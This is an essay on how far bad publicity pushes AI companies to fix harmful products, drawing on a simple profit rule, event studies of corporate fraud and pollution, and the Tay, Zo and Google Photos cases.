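# Bad publicity as a reason for AI companies to fix their products, and the harms it leaves unaddressed

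## Why bad publicity can make a company fix its product

On Wednesday 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked with people on Twitter and soon began to post abuse. By Friday the company had taken Tay offline and its head of research had apologised for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). AI products also harm a teacher who spends extra evenings working out which essays a chatbot wrote, and an illustrator whose regular clients now make their own pictures with an image generator, but neither loss makes the kind of news story that prompted Microsoft to act.

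Companies that sell AI products often respond quickly to public embarrassment by withdrawing a feature or adding a filter. Economists and legal scholars have a fairly standard explanation: a bad reputation hurts business, so a company has a reason to protect its reputation even when no law requires it to. The same explanation predicts a weak response, or none, when the losses fall on people who don't buy from the company or are spread thinly over many people. People disagree about whether governments should step in for those losses, and much of the disagreement is about how much bad publicity can do alone.

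### What a company loses with its good name

The finance scholar Jonathan Karpoff defines a company's reputation as the value of the better terms it gets because those who deal with it expect fair treatment. This is narrower than the everyday sense of what people think of somebody, but it can be measured in dollars. Customers pay a little more or stay longer, good engineers take the job, suppliers extend credit, and investors accept a lower return. These are all trading partners, meaning anyone who deals with the company and can withdraw. When misconduct comes out and some of them withdraw, the company's reputational penalty is the business it loses, not counting fines and damages.

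Bad publicity can make a company fix its product even if nobody is angry. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, distinguishes reputational sanctions from stigma. With stigma, members of a community set out to punish a wrongdoer, usually giving something up to do so. With a reputational sanction, people learn that the wrongdoer is worse to deal with than they thought, and they leave for their own sake. A bank that reads about an abusive chatbot will hesitate to put it on the bank's website, whatever other banks do. A boycott is harder to achieve because each participant gives something up and it fails unless many others join.

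The idea that markets reward safe products is much older than AI. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then affiliated with OpenAI, set out the conditions for this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The company has to know how safe its product is. Customers have to be able to find out too, either before they buy or from harms that come to light later, and they have to care enough to pay less or go elsewhere. Askell and colleagues doubted that AI markets met these conditions, because buyers can't inspect a neural network, just as they can't check the software in an aircraft, and developers themselves have trouble predicting failures. A news story about a failure partly addresses this by giving buyers information that most of them could not have got alone.

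### The steps between a harm and a fix

Several things have to happen before a harm leads to a repair, and the process can stall at any point. Somebody has to suffer the harm and notice it. Tay's abusive posts were easy to notice because they appeared on a public page under the product's name. A teacher notices the extra hours of work but may never be sure whether AI wrote a particular essay, and an illustrator notices having less work in the spring, which could have other causes.

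Somebody then has to trace the harm to a product. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) studies responses to entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI. It reports that 29% of the incidents with a recorded response had no known developer or deployer (the organisation that puts a system to use), about three times the share in the database as a whole. This implies that roughly one in ten recorded incidents has no known company behind it, even though somebody noticed the harm and wrote it up.

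The story also has to reach people who do business with the company, and companies seldom volunteer it. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in those filings. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found public statements by the responsible party in 541 of 1,060 incidents, but these typically came after press scrutiny, legal threats or a backlash, and few committed anyone to a remedy. Journalists, researchers and aggrieved users therefore do most of the reporting.

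After trading partners have had a chance to react, someone inside the company weighs the business at risk against the cost of a fix. That cost includes engineers' time and any revenue the company gives up by restricting the product. Tay was a research project, so switching it off was presumably cheap. Fixing an image generator trained on pictures from the web could cost far more, because satisfying illustrators might mean paying for the pictures or retraining the model without them.

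### The company's sum and society's

The comparison fits on one line. A company that cares only about profit fixes a defect when

q × a × L > C

where q is the chance that the harm becomes public, a is the chance that people trace it to the company, L is the business the company would then lose, and C is the cost of the fix. Once a scandal has broken, q and a are both 1, and only L and C matter. This is one reason why repairs tend to follow headlines. A defect that seemed unlikely ever to come out may not have been worth $2 million to fix last week, and can be worth it today without having changed at all.

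Society gains from the fix whenever H > C, where H is the total harm the fix would prevent, whoever suffers it. The company's rule doesn't include H, so H can affect the decision only by changing L. L can be larger or smaller than H. For example, a company may spend heavily to remove an output that embarrassed it but hurt hardly anyone.

An invented example shows the more worrying direction. Suppose a company sells an AI bookkeeping assistant for $240 a year. A tax defect makes the assistant miscalculate some customers' returns. A reminder defect makes it send mistaken payment demands to people who have never bought the product, and each of them loses about $10 worth of time sorting it out. Everyone knows about both defects and whose product is at fault, so q and a are both 1.

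| | Tax defect | Reminder defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People harmed | 1,000 customers | 500,000 outsiders |
| Loss to each | $5,000 | $10 |
| Total harm (H) | $5 million | $5 million |
| Subscribers who leave | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Business lost in a year (L) | $4.8 million | $240,000 |
| Cost of the fix (C) | $2 million | $2 million |
| Does the company fix it? | Yes | No |

Each repair would leave society $3 million better off, but the company fixes only the tax defect. Most of the 20,000 subscribers who leave over that defect have not lost any money. They leave because they might be next. No subscriber has that worry about the payment demands, so the thousand who leave over them do it on principle. Counting one year of lost fees, about 8,300 would have to leave before the reminder fix paid for itself. Even counting five years, the company loses only $1.2 million, which is less than the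 fix would cost.

Errors don't always become public or get traced to the product that caused them, so the company may leave the tax defect unfixed too. If there is a 60% chance that the story comes out and a 60% chance that anyone then traces the error to the assistant, the expected loss is about $1.7 million, which is less than the fix costs.

The result in this example depends mostly on the numbers of departing subscribers, which are made up. Only evidence can show whether real customers behave this way, though several of the studies Iacobucci reviews found significant losses only where the victims had dealt with the company. His model deliberately leaves out harm to strangers. In it, a company obeys a law when the cost of obeying is smaller than the expected fine plus the future profit it would lose if its reputation were damaged. If no law applies, the expected fine is zero, and the condition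 is close to the rule above.

In his model, L also depends on how other companies behave, because customers learn from a company's misconduct only by comparing it with its competitors. If careful companies avoid a wrong that careless ones commit, an offender's profits fall from those of a company with a good name to those of a company with a bad one. But if every company commits the wrong, customers can't use it to tell who is careful, and a company that reformed alone would gain at most the difference in profits between an average name and a good one. In the illustrator's case, if the companies behind all the leading image generators trained them on artists' work without asking, news that one company did so gives its customers little reason to switch.

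An externality is a cost that a company's activity imposes on others and that the company does not pay. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. A brake failure can injure the driver, who may never buy a Volkswagen again, but it can also injure a pedestrian, who may never have planned to buy one. The harm to the pedestrian is the externality. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harms because they pay for the prevention while society gets the benefit.

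The assumption that a company cares only about profit is a simplification, and Askell and colleagues say they don't find it plausible. People run companies, and people care about not hurting others. The formula covers some of this concern, since an engineer who threatens to resign is a trading partner and counts towards L, but it leaves out a manager who fixes the reminder defect because it is the decent thing to do. Askell and colleagues treat the assumption as a kind of worst case, which seems right, because the rule describes how much care to expect from a company when conscience adds nothing.

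Companies' securities filings provide some evidence of whether they otherwise take harm to outsiders into account. US law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so they have to disclose harm to outsiders only when it threatens the company's finances. For each AI incident they studied, Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether the company's filings had listed that type of risk before the incident or soon after it. The filings listed the risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, and for 2% of what the study calls social system harms, such as disinformation. There was no matching disclosure for 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups, and 78% of those that harmed society at large.

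This roughly fits the rule, though the evidence is indirect, because filings record what companies disclose and not what the incidents cost them. But "Economic and cultural devaluation", the risk type closest to the illustrator's complaint, is among the better disclosed, and Allmendinger and colleagues class it with the risks that reach a company's own finances. L may therefore include some of the harm to artists after all.

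### Diffuse, indirect, third-party and hard to trace

Writers on AI policy often mention four features of neglected harms together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, and that many harms fall on third parties. The features do often occur together, and Noam Kolt describes a case with all four in an article for the Washington University Law Review. A programmer uses an AI tool to write code, the code contains a security flaw, and most of the damage falls on the people who later use the software, though they never used the tool and may not know it exists.

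Each can still occur without the others. A diffuse harm is a loss spread over so many people that each has little reason or means to act on it. The victims may well be customers. If the bookkeeping company overcharged every subscriber by 50 cents a month, the harm would be diffuse, but also direct and easy to trace.

An indirect harm, which reaches people through what others do with a product, can be concentrated on one identifiable person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of someone using an AI system to make intimate images of a person without their consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm, and the company can blame the user who requested the images.

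A third party is someone affected by a product who has no dealings with its maker, such as the pedestrian in front of the Volkswagen. That harm is direct and concentrated, and investigators will probably trace it within days, but the pedestrian is not a customer and so cannot take their business elsewhere. Harm can also be hard to trace, even for a paying customer. A software firm that finds a security hole in its product may be unable to tell whether the AI tool it pays for or one of its engineers wrote the faulty line.

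These features affect different terms in the company's calculation. Poor traceability lowers a. Harm to third parties adds little to L, since the victims have no business to withdraw. Indirectness can lower both a and L, because someone between the company and the victim may take the blame; Kolt notes that engineers who failed to check the code might be liable themselves. Diffuseness lowers q, since a loss of ten dollars rarely makes the news, and it also makes it hard for victims to organise. A remedy for one feature may do nothing for another. Better records of which model produced which output, for example, would raise a but would not help the pedestrian.

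The teacher's extra marking has all four features to some degree. A student stands between the chatbot and the teacher, the teacher is often not the chatbot company's customer, a great many schools share the burden, and nothing in an essay shows which chatbot wrote it. The illustrator's position is more mixed. The client's choice makes the harm indirect, and a commission that never arrives doesn't come with the name of the generator that replaced it. Where a generator imitates a particular artist's style on request, however, the artist can see well enough what has happened. (Part of the illustrator's loss is also the ordinary loss of any seller who meets a cheaper rival, which economists treat as a separate matter, a pecuniary externality.)

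### Why half a million victims may do nothing

The 500,000 people who received mistaken payment demands have $5 million at stake between them, but each has only a little. The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) that such groups usually stay quiet, even when no one in them is lazy or misinformed.

Suppose a campaign costing $100,000 would certainly force the company to pay each victim $10. The victims as a group would come out far ahead, but a single victim who paid for the campaign would spend $100,000 to recover $10. If an organiser instead asks each victim for 20 cents, each can reason that one contribution will almost certainly not change whether the campaign succeeds, and that if it does succeed, they will get the $10 whether or not they contributed. So each keeps the 20 cents and the campaign doesn't happen, even if every victim wants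 it to.

*Collective action* (Olson, 2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics, makes the same point with fractions. In a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit of whatever he does for the group, and in a group of a million each gets a millionth. Members can still act together if the group is small enough for them to bargain with each other, or if it has what Olson calls selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has done his share. A member with much more to lose than the others may also find it worth acting alone, and the others then benefit without contributing. For example, a large picture agency might sue an AI company over losses that thousands of freelancers would each have put up with.

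People complain about companies all the time, in huge numbers and without any organisation. Olson's theory of collective action allows for this, because it applies to sacrifices large enough to notice. He made the point about voting, quoting Samuel Johnson's remark that most of the English would have voted to bring back the exiled Stuart kings but would not have given twenty shillings to do it. Voting or signing a petition takes so little effort that people hardly notice it, and the same is true of posting an angry complaint about a chatbot. Since such complaints can create bad publicity, the theory gives less reason to doubt that people will create it than to doubt that they will organise lawsuits, lobbying or long boycotts.

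That concession helps outsiders less than it may seem to. Customers who leave for their own sake don't need to organise, as Iacobucci points out. Because outsiders cannot leave, once they have made their complaint public they depend on the customers' sympathy, or on the sort of deliberate, burdensome pressure that large groups are bad at producing.

Other people may act for a group that has not organised. Olson admits that his theory explains little about philanthropic groups, whose members work on behalf of somebody else, and in a 1971 appendix he accepts the economist Richard Wagner's point that politicians seeking votes may serve a group that has no organisation. He also thought that large lobbies are mostly by-products of organisations people join for other reasons, such as insurance, a professional journal or a job requirement. A teachers' union fits this description, and it can use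 the dues it already collects to lobby about chatbots. Freelance illustrators who belong to no such body are closer to Olson's "forgotten groups", who "suffer in silence". His examples included migrant farm workers, taxpayers and consumers.

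## What other industries showed before AI

Since the 1980s, finance researchers have studied whether real companies lose customers, as the bookkeeping company did, after fraud, pollution or mis-selling financial products. They can rarely count departing customers, so most use share prices. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so investors who expect customers to leave or lenders to charge more will pay less for it as soon as they hear the news, well before the effects appear in the company's accounts.

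### Separating lost reputation from fines

An event study estimates what a piece of news cost a company from the unusual movement of its share price around that date. The price would have moved a little anyway, so researchers need a benchmark, and they usually take it from how the share tends to move with the market:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is its average return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from a period before the news, often about a year of trading days, and then add up the abnormal returns over the few days around the news.

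Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a β of 1.2 and an α of about zero. A regulator announces a penalty against it, and over three days the market falls 1% while the company's shares fall 4.2%. The market's fall accounts for 1.2 points, and the other 3 points, or $300 million, are the abnormal loss. If the company has to pay a $40 million fine and $60 million to its customers, the estimated reputational penalty is the remaining $200 million.

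Nobody observes the reputational penalty directly. Researchers estimate it by subtracting every other measurable loss from the fall in a company's market value, so any loss they leave out is counted as reputational. This matters in accounting fraud because when a company turns out to have overstated its profits, its shares fall partly because they were overpriced, which would happen even if every customer stayed. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimates this correction separately. The 585 companies in the study lost 38% of their market value on average when news of the misconduct came out. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $380 million, which the paper's percentages divide into about $93 million of correction, $33 million of expected legal penalties and $253 million of lost reputation. Reputation therefore accounts for two-thirds of the loss,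 but would have appeared to account for 91% if the correction had not been separated out.

### Fraud and pollution

In an influential earlier study, published in 1993, Karpoff and the economist John Lott measured how share values changed after the first press reports of 132 cases of alleged or actual corporate fraud from 1978 to 1987. The average company lost $60.8 million, and fines, restitution and other legal costs made up only 5.5% of that, according to a University of Washington news article about the research. Karpoff attributed the rest to lost sales and higher costs. Speaking during the collapse of the energy company Enron, he said he thought it fitted the pattern. Its profitable operations depended on buyers and sellers of electricity trusting it to honour its deals, so they failed along with the fraudulent ones. He concluded that new accounting rules would cost a lot and achieve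 little, because companies already have to "keep their noses clean in order to make a profit".

The result for pollution was very different. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost market value when news of a violation broke, but that the losses were similar in size to the legal penalties. The asset manager Mirova gives the details in a summary of the paper. Across 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, share values fell by an average of 1.69% when the first news was an allegation and 1.58% when it was a formal charge. In the cases with data on penalties, fines or damages averaged $13.2 million and compliance or clean-up costs averaged $93.6 million.

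Mirova's figures put legal penalties at 2.26% of a company's market value and the share loss in the same cases at 0.62%, which is hardly a "similar magnitude". Investors may have expected part of the penalty before the newspaper reported anything. Either way, legal penalties leave little or no share loss to attribute to lost reputation. When Karpoff and colleagues excluded cases that first came to light at settlement, about a fifth of the share loss remained after accounting for legal penalties, and that remainder was not distinguishable from zero. Share losses were larger when the eventual fine or damage award was larger, and the type of environmental harm made no detectable difference.

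Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reran the 2005 study's analysis and got the same result, then repeated it on more recent violations. Share prices fell less after the newer violations, and the reputational part of the fall was still indistinguishable from zero on average. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' value. If legal penalties are the main discipline on companies for this kind of harm, as the 2005 study concluded, that discipline had weakened.

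*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, a 1999 forerunner of the pollution study by Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, gives the usual explanation. An electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer and harms fishermen downstream. The fishermen aren't its customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Its customers have no selfish reason to leave, because their parts are still plated as well as before. A company that defrauds its customers, by contrast, harms the people whose repeat business it wants.

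Karpoff, Lott and Rankine also set out the opposing view, which several economists held at the time. A company that falsifies its discharge records may make customers wonder what else it falsifies, including its product tests. Some customers and employees also object to pollution itself, and to avoid a polluter, customers will pay slightly higher prices and employees will accept slightly lower wages. Both surely happen, but the averages suggest that between 1980 and 2000 they either happened rarely or didn't cost the polluters much.

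### Forty British penalties

Fraud and pollution differ in many ways besides who is harmed, including how regulators treat them and which industries the companies come from. A better test would compare harm to trading partners with harm to third parties within a single set of penalties. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) makes this comparison.

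Between 2001 and early 2011, Britain's Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally kept quiet about an investigation until it was over, then announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation together. In the United States, the same information can come out over years, through leaks, charges, settlements and private lawsuits, and researchers have to guess which day's share price to look at. Armour and colleagues started with 341 British cases and kept the 40 that involved a listed company or its subsidiary and had no leak, unstated compensation or competing news that could obscure the effect on the share price.

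In 26 of the cases, the company had wronged its customers or investors, for example by mis-selling a financial product or withholding news it should have disclosed to the market. In the other 14, it had wronged third parties, typically through weak checks against money laundering or failures to report trades in other companies' shares. The table gives averages over the three days around the announcement, as a percentage of the company's market value.

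| | Share-price reaction | Fine | Compensation | Change attributed to reputation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 40 cases | −1.68 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −1.41 |
| Customers or investors harmed | −2.62 | 0.13 | 0.18 | −2.31 |
| Third parties harmed | +0.24 | 0.19 | 0 | +0.43 |

Armour and colleagues' main finding, that reputational losses are about nine times the penalty, comes from the top row. That ratio counts only fines as the penalty, and it is closer to five with compensation included. The bottom row, which matters more here, shows that companies that had wronged third parties lost nothing beyond the fine. Their shares rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance.

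An earlier version of the paper quotes a 2009 complaint in *The Times* that companies saw the regulator's fines as "no different from paying the quarterly phone bill". Going by Armour and colleagues' numbers, the complaint was wrong about mis-selling but roughly right about money laundering. In a VoxEU column, they concluded that fines should be much larger when the victims are third parties.

The loss in the middle row is hard to explain by lost profits alone, without any damage to reputation. A bank that has to stop mis-selling a product loses the profits from it, and investors will mark its shares down for that. If this explained the whole loss, profitable wrongs should have led to larger losses than unprofitable ones. Armour and colleagues found that the losses were about the same for wrongs that had clearly been profitable and wrongs that hadn't, such as careless handling of customers'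 data.

The third-party result is less secure. It rests on 14 cases, and the test statistic implies a margin of error of roughly two percentage points either way, so a real reputational loss of 1% could easily have gone undetected. The gap between the two groups also shrank from 2.8 points to 1.5 after controlling for company size, the size of the payment, the sector and the financial crisis, although it remained statistically significant. Most of these third-party wrongs also had no identifiable victims. A missing trade report, for example, harms people only in a very abstract sense, and it would be surprising if customers had been upset. The regulator did take these wrongs seriously, since the fines were larger relative to company value than those for harming customers.

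### A correction for unpublished results

Studies that find a large fall in share prices are more likely to be published than studies that find nothing, so the published average overstates the loss. In *Financial Crime and Punishment*, de Batz and Kočenda (2023) collected 480 estimates from 111 event studies of financial crime by listed companies. The published estimates averaged a loss of 4.8% over the days around the news. After correcting for the missing results, they estimated the loss at 2.1%.

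The correction probably reduces the reputational part of the loss most, because fines and settlements are known amounts that don't change when the share-price estimates are adjusted. If they come to 0.5% of a company's value, the part attributed to reputation falls from 4.3% to 1.6%, a drop of almost two-thirds. The older fraud studies show reputational losses far larger than legal penalties, and those ratios may therefore be too high.

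The corrected loss of 2.1% for fraud is not far above the 1.69% loss that followed a first allegation of an environmental violation, though the two figures cover slightly different numbers of days and nobody has corrected the pollution figure. So fraud and pollution may differ less in how far shares fall than in how much of the fall legal costs can explain. The British figures are easier to compare because both groups of cases come from one study that used one method.

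### When customers took the outsiders' side

During the 1990s, activists campaigned against conditions in Indonesian factories that made shoes and clothes for Nike, Reebok, Adidas and other brands. The workers were employed by the brands' contractors and, much like the fishermen, had no business they could withdraw from Nike. If harm to outsiders never affected a company's sales, we would expect the campaign to have achieved nothing.

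In *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (2010), Harrison and Scorse measured how anti-sweatshop campaigns affected factory wages. They compared wage growth before and after the campaigns began at foreign-owned and exporting factories in the regions and sectors that activists had targeted. The campaigns raised real wages at the targeted factories by a large amount. Investment and profits fell, and smaller plants became more likely to close.

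Their working paper, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), reported that real wages for unskilled workers at targeted plants rose by 50%. That figure combines the effect of the campaigns with the effect of increases in Indonesia's minimum wage during the same years. The paper separates the two effects for employment. The higher minimum wage reduced employment among unskilled workers, but the campaigns did not, because surviving plants hired enough people to make up for the plants that closed. The campaigns probably did encourage some factories to leave the country.

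The activists raised L, the business that Nike stood to lose. They could do this partly because people wear Nike's name on their feet, and a customer who has read about the factories may feel implicated in a way that somebody buying plated metal parts does not. The activists could also trace the harm, since Harrison and Scorse were able to identify the districts where the brands' plants stood. The activists' demands were simple enough for a company to meet and for outsiders to check.

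Somebody also had to keep the campaign going for years on behalf of strangers, the kind of effort Olson admitted his theory explained poorly. The government was also pushing wages up. It is hard to know how the campaigners would have done without that, but an employer who already has to raise pay for legal reasons has less to gain from resisting their remaining demands.

Disclosure of toxic emissions affects a different part of the calculation by raising q and a, the chances that a harm comes out and that people trace it. Since the late 1980s, US law has required many factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and the government publishes the figures. This makes the harm public and ties it to a named company without a leak or a lawsuit, but it doesn't give the electroplater's customers any new reason to care.

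*Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) cites four studies to support the point that investors may penalise companies that reveal a poor environmental record. But one of those studies, by Karpoff and colleagues (2005), attributed the losses mainly to legal costs. An investor who sells after reading a bad emissions figure may expect a clean-up order. If so, the figure affects the share price because the law could make the company pay for a clean-up, and the same figure might have little effect in a country without that law.

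Published figures can also help people who do have something to withhold from a company. A company that burns waste will eventually want a site for another incinerator, and Karpoff, Lott and Rankine mention the argument that a bad record makes the next site more expensive to get. The site's neighbours aren't customers, but the company needs their cooperation, or at least that of their local officials. Disclosure works this way only if the company needs something from the people who read the figures.

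### What share prices miss

Event studies can miss large losses at very large companies. If a company is worth $2 trillion, a scandal that costs it $1 billion in lost business lowers its value by 0.05%, which no event study could distinguish from ordinary daily changes in the share price. But avoiding a $1 billion loss would justify almost any repair, so when researchers find no reputational penalty at a very large company, the loss may still be many times the cost of fixing the product.

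News also has to surprise investors to move a share price. Brady (2018), in *Investor Assessment of Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, suggests that share-price falls after violations shrank over time because investors had begun to follow companies' environmental records more closely, and so were less often surprised. If investors already assume that a company pollutes, they already pay less for its shares, and the price barely moves when a scandal breaks. Brady thinks polluters may face a long-term reputational penalty that price changes over two or three days don't capture.

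A fall in the share price doesn't show what the company did next, either. The fraud and pollution studies measure how much pressure a company came under, but not whether it then stopped polluting or retrained its sales staff. Harrison and Scorse's study is unusual in measuring how the outsiders fared, and it found an improvement.

Changes that companies make before any scandal are the hardest to detect. Event studies include only misconduct that somebody discovered, and de Batz and Kočenda cite an estimate that US authorities catch and punish just 3.5% of financial misrepresentations. The studies also omit companies that avoided misconduct because they feared the publicity, since there was no news about them to study. If that fear had persuaded every electroplater in America to treat its waste, reputation would have had a large effect, but there would have been no dumping cases to study and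 no share-price data to prove it.

Fear of bad publicity could matter even for harm to third parties, where the measured penalty is close to zero, because many managers may not know that the penalty is so small. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine mention survey evidence that managers comply with environmental rules because they care about their company's image. Some of these managers probably overestimate what a scandal would cost and spend money to avoid a loss of business that would not have happened.

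## Tay, Google Photos and facial recognition, 2015 to 2021

Outsiders can often test an AI product to find out whether the company fixed it, which share prices don't show. Journalists have searched Google's photo app for gorillas and spent more than a year talking to a Microsoft chatbot. Researchers have run the same photographs through commercial face-analysis software twice, fifteen months apart. We know from these tests what several companies did after a public embarrassment, as well as what they promised.

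### Tay and its successor

Microsoft designed Tay to talk like a young American and to learn from whoever wrote to it. The bot absorbed new material immediately, and a "repeat after me" function let users dictate the exact words of a tweet, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*. Users needed persistence but little skill to corrupt it. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that within hours the account was repeating racial and political abuse, and that it then began to generate its own. Ingram (2016), writing in Fortune, described posts that denied the Holocaust and insulted a prominent female game developer.

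On Thursday 24 March, Microsoft called Tay a machine-learning project, conceded that some of its replies were "inappropriate" and said it was working on a fix. A spokesperson also blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". By Friday, Microsoft had withdrawn Tay. Peter Lee, the head of its research arm, wrote in his apology that the tweets "do not represent who we are or what we stand for", and that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could "better anticipate malicious intent". Five days later, Microsoft accidentally put the bot back on Twitter during a test, and Tay posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft took it down again and never relaunched it.

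Blaming the users was partly fair, but another chatbot had survived similar attacks. The head of Pandorabots, a chatbot platform company, told Quartz that trolls had organised several times to corrupt its bot Mitsuku and had failed. Mitsuku could remember details within a conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything it learned before it could use that with other people. Microsoft could presumably have repaired Tay in the same way, but it would have had to pay supervisors and give up instant learning, which was much of the point of the experiment.

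In December 2016, Microsoft released a second chatbot, Zo. It was at first available only on the messaging app Kik, where users found it harder to trick, eWeek reported. Microsoft had programmed it to avoid politics and religion. A Quartz writer talked to Zo on and off for more than a year. When the writer said "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied with sympathy and asked what had happened. When the writer added "for being Muslim", Zo said it had no interest in chatting about religion. It gave a friendly answer to a plan to go to church on Sunday but dismissed a mention of a song played at a bar mitzvah. If a user kept returning to a forbidden subject, Zo ended the conversation.

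Developers commonly used lists of forbidden words at the time, according to a summary on The Society Pages of Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor's *Let's Talk About Race* (2018), a paper about chatbots and race. The paper attributes part of chatbots' difficulty with race to software that works on the form of a sentence more than its meaning. Quartz gave the example of "We're all Jews here" and "They're all Jews here", which a list that blocks the word "Jews" would treat alike.

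Microsoft had aimed Zo at teenagers, and the forbidden words led it to snub Jewish and Muslim teenagers who had abused nobody. Each snub was a small harm that would not have made the news on its own, so the harm was diffuse even though it fell on Microsoft's own users. The ban also did not always work. In 2017 Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent", and Microsoft said it had taken action. In July 2018, shortly after Quartz asked for comment, Zo became milder about some of the words Quartz's writer had been testing, though it still eventually left the conversation. Its replies to other blocked words did not change. Microsoft withdrew Zo from its last platforms in 2019, according to Wikipedia's *Zo (bot)*.

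### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Google had a similar embarrassment nine months before Tay. Its Photos app, released in May 2015, automatically sorted people's pictures under labels. On 28 June, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), the programmer Jacky Alciné found that the app had filed pictures of himself and a friend, both Black, under "Gorillas". He posted a screenshot on Twitter that got more than 15,000 retweets (Wen and Holweg, *A phenomenological perspective on AI ethical failures*, 2023).

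Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, replied to Alciné in about two hours and asked to look at his account data. A couple of hours later he said a fix was on the way, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* quoted him as saying the error had been "high on my list of bugs you 'never' want to see happen". Google would stop using the label and was also working on longer-term fixes.

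Two and a half years later, reporters tested Google Photos with 40,000 images for WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018). The app found pandas and poodles easily, but returned no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it had blocked all four words. Searches for baboons, gibbons and orangutans still worked.

*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), published in The New York Times, describes a test with a much smaller collection of 44 images. The collection included baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys, but the only primates Google's app recognised were lemurs. Eight years after Google's apology, the block was still in place and had apparently grown to cover more primates. A Google spokesman said the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

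Two former employees told the newspaper that Google had trained the software on too few photos of Black people and hadn't asked enough of its staff to try the feature before release. The company says it has since diversified its image collections. That may well be true, but users can't check whether the original error is gone while the labels stay blocked. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a related product, it returned pictures of other gorillas but didn't name the animal. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, guessed that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people but didn't want to risk their reputations on it.

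The scandal had been Google's, but Apple's app failed on the same animals, and Apple declined to explain why. If Apple had switched the labels off on purpose, as the reporters thought, then Google's bad publicity had changed a competitor's product. An event study of Google's shares would not have measured that effect.

### Withdrawing, suppressing and repairing

Microsoft withdrew Tay, which ended both the abuse and whatever people had enjoyed about the bot. Google left its image-recognition software running but stopped it from showing one of its mistakes, and Microsoft did much the same by barring Zo from certain subjects. To fix the cause rather than suppress a symptom, a company has to change whatever produced the mistake, such as the training photos or the way a chatbot learns from strangers.

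The rule from the bookkeeping example predicts whether a company will act, but not which of these responses it will choose. A company that cares only about profit will choose the cheapest one that stops the loss of business, and blocking a word costs almost nothing. A repair costs more and may protect the company's reputation less, because a single screenshot can start a scandal.

WIRED put the number of Google Photos users at 500 million. Suppose, for illustration, that each user keeps 200 pictures of people and the software puts an insulting label on one picture in a million. It would then mislabel 100,000 of the 100 billion pictures. A thousandfold improvement would prevent 99,900 of those insults, but the remaining 100 could still produce the same headlines. Even if Google cut the error rate to one in 100 billion, the chance of at least one more insult would be about 63%. The thousandfold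 improvement would bring nearly all the benefit to the people in the pictures, but Google's reputation would remain at risk until there were no mistakes left.

The block does remove the insult completely, though, and very few people need to search their photos for gorillas. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, told The New York Times that she had supported removing the label "at least for a while". For this harm, blocking the label may have been the best fix available, for the public as well as for Google.

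The Google Photos fix can't help with other mistakes caused by the same shortage of photos. Years later, during internal testing, Google's Nest home-security camera, which was meant to tell familiar people from strangers, mistook some Black people for animals. Google fixed the problem before customers had the product, according to a former employee. The 2015 scandal may have taught Google's testers what to look for and so prevented a second scandal without anyone outside the company knowing. But one anonymous recollection is weak evidence that it did.

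Google Photos still blocks some search terms, and not only those linked to a scandal. In August 2026 a user complained that the app would not search for "weed" or "cannabis", although "hemp" brought up the same pictures, according to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026).

### An audit that put names to the errors

Most errors in face-analysis software are less obvious than the one in Alciné's screenshot. If a program guesses that a woman is a man, she may never find out, and if she does, she can't tell whether it makes the same mistake with everybody. To see a pattern, somebody has to run the program on many faces and count the errors.

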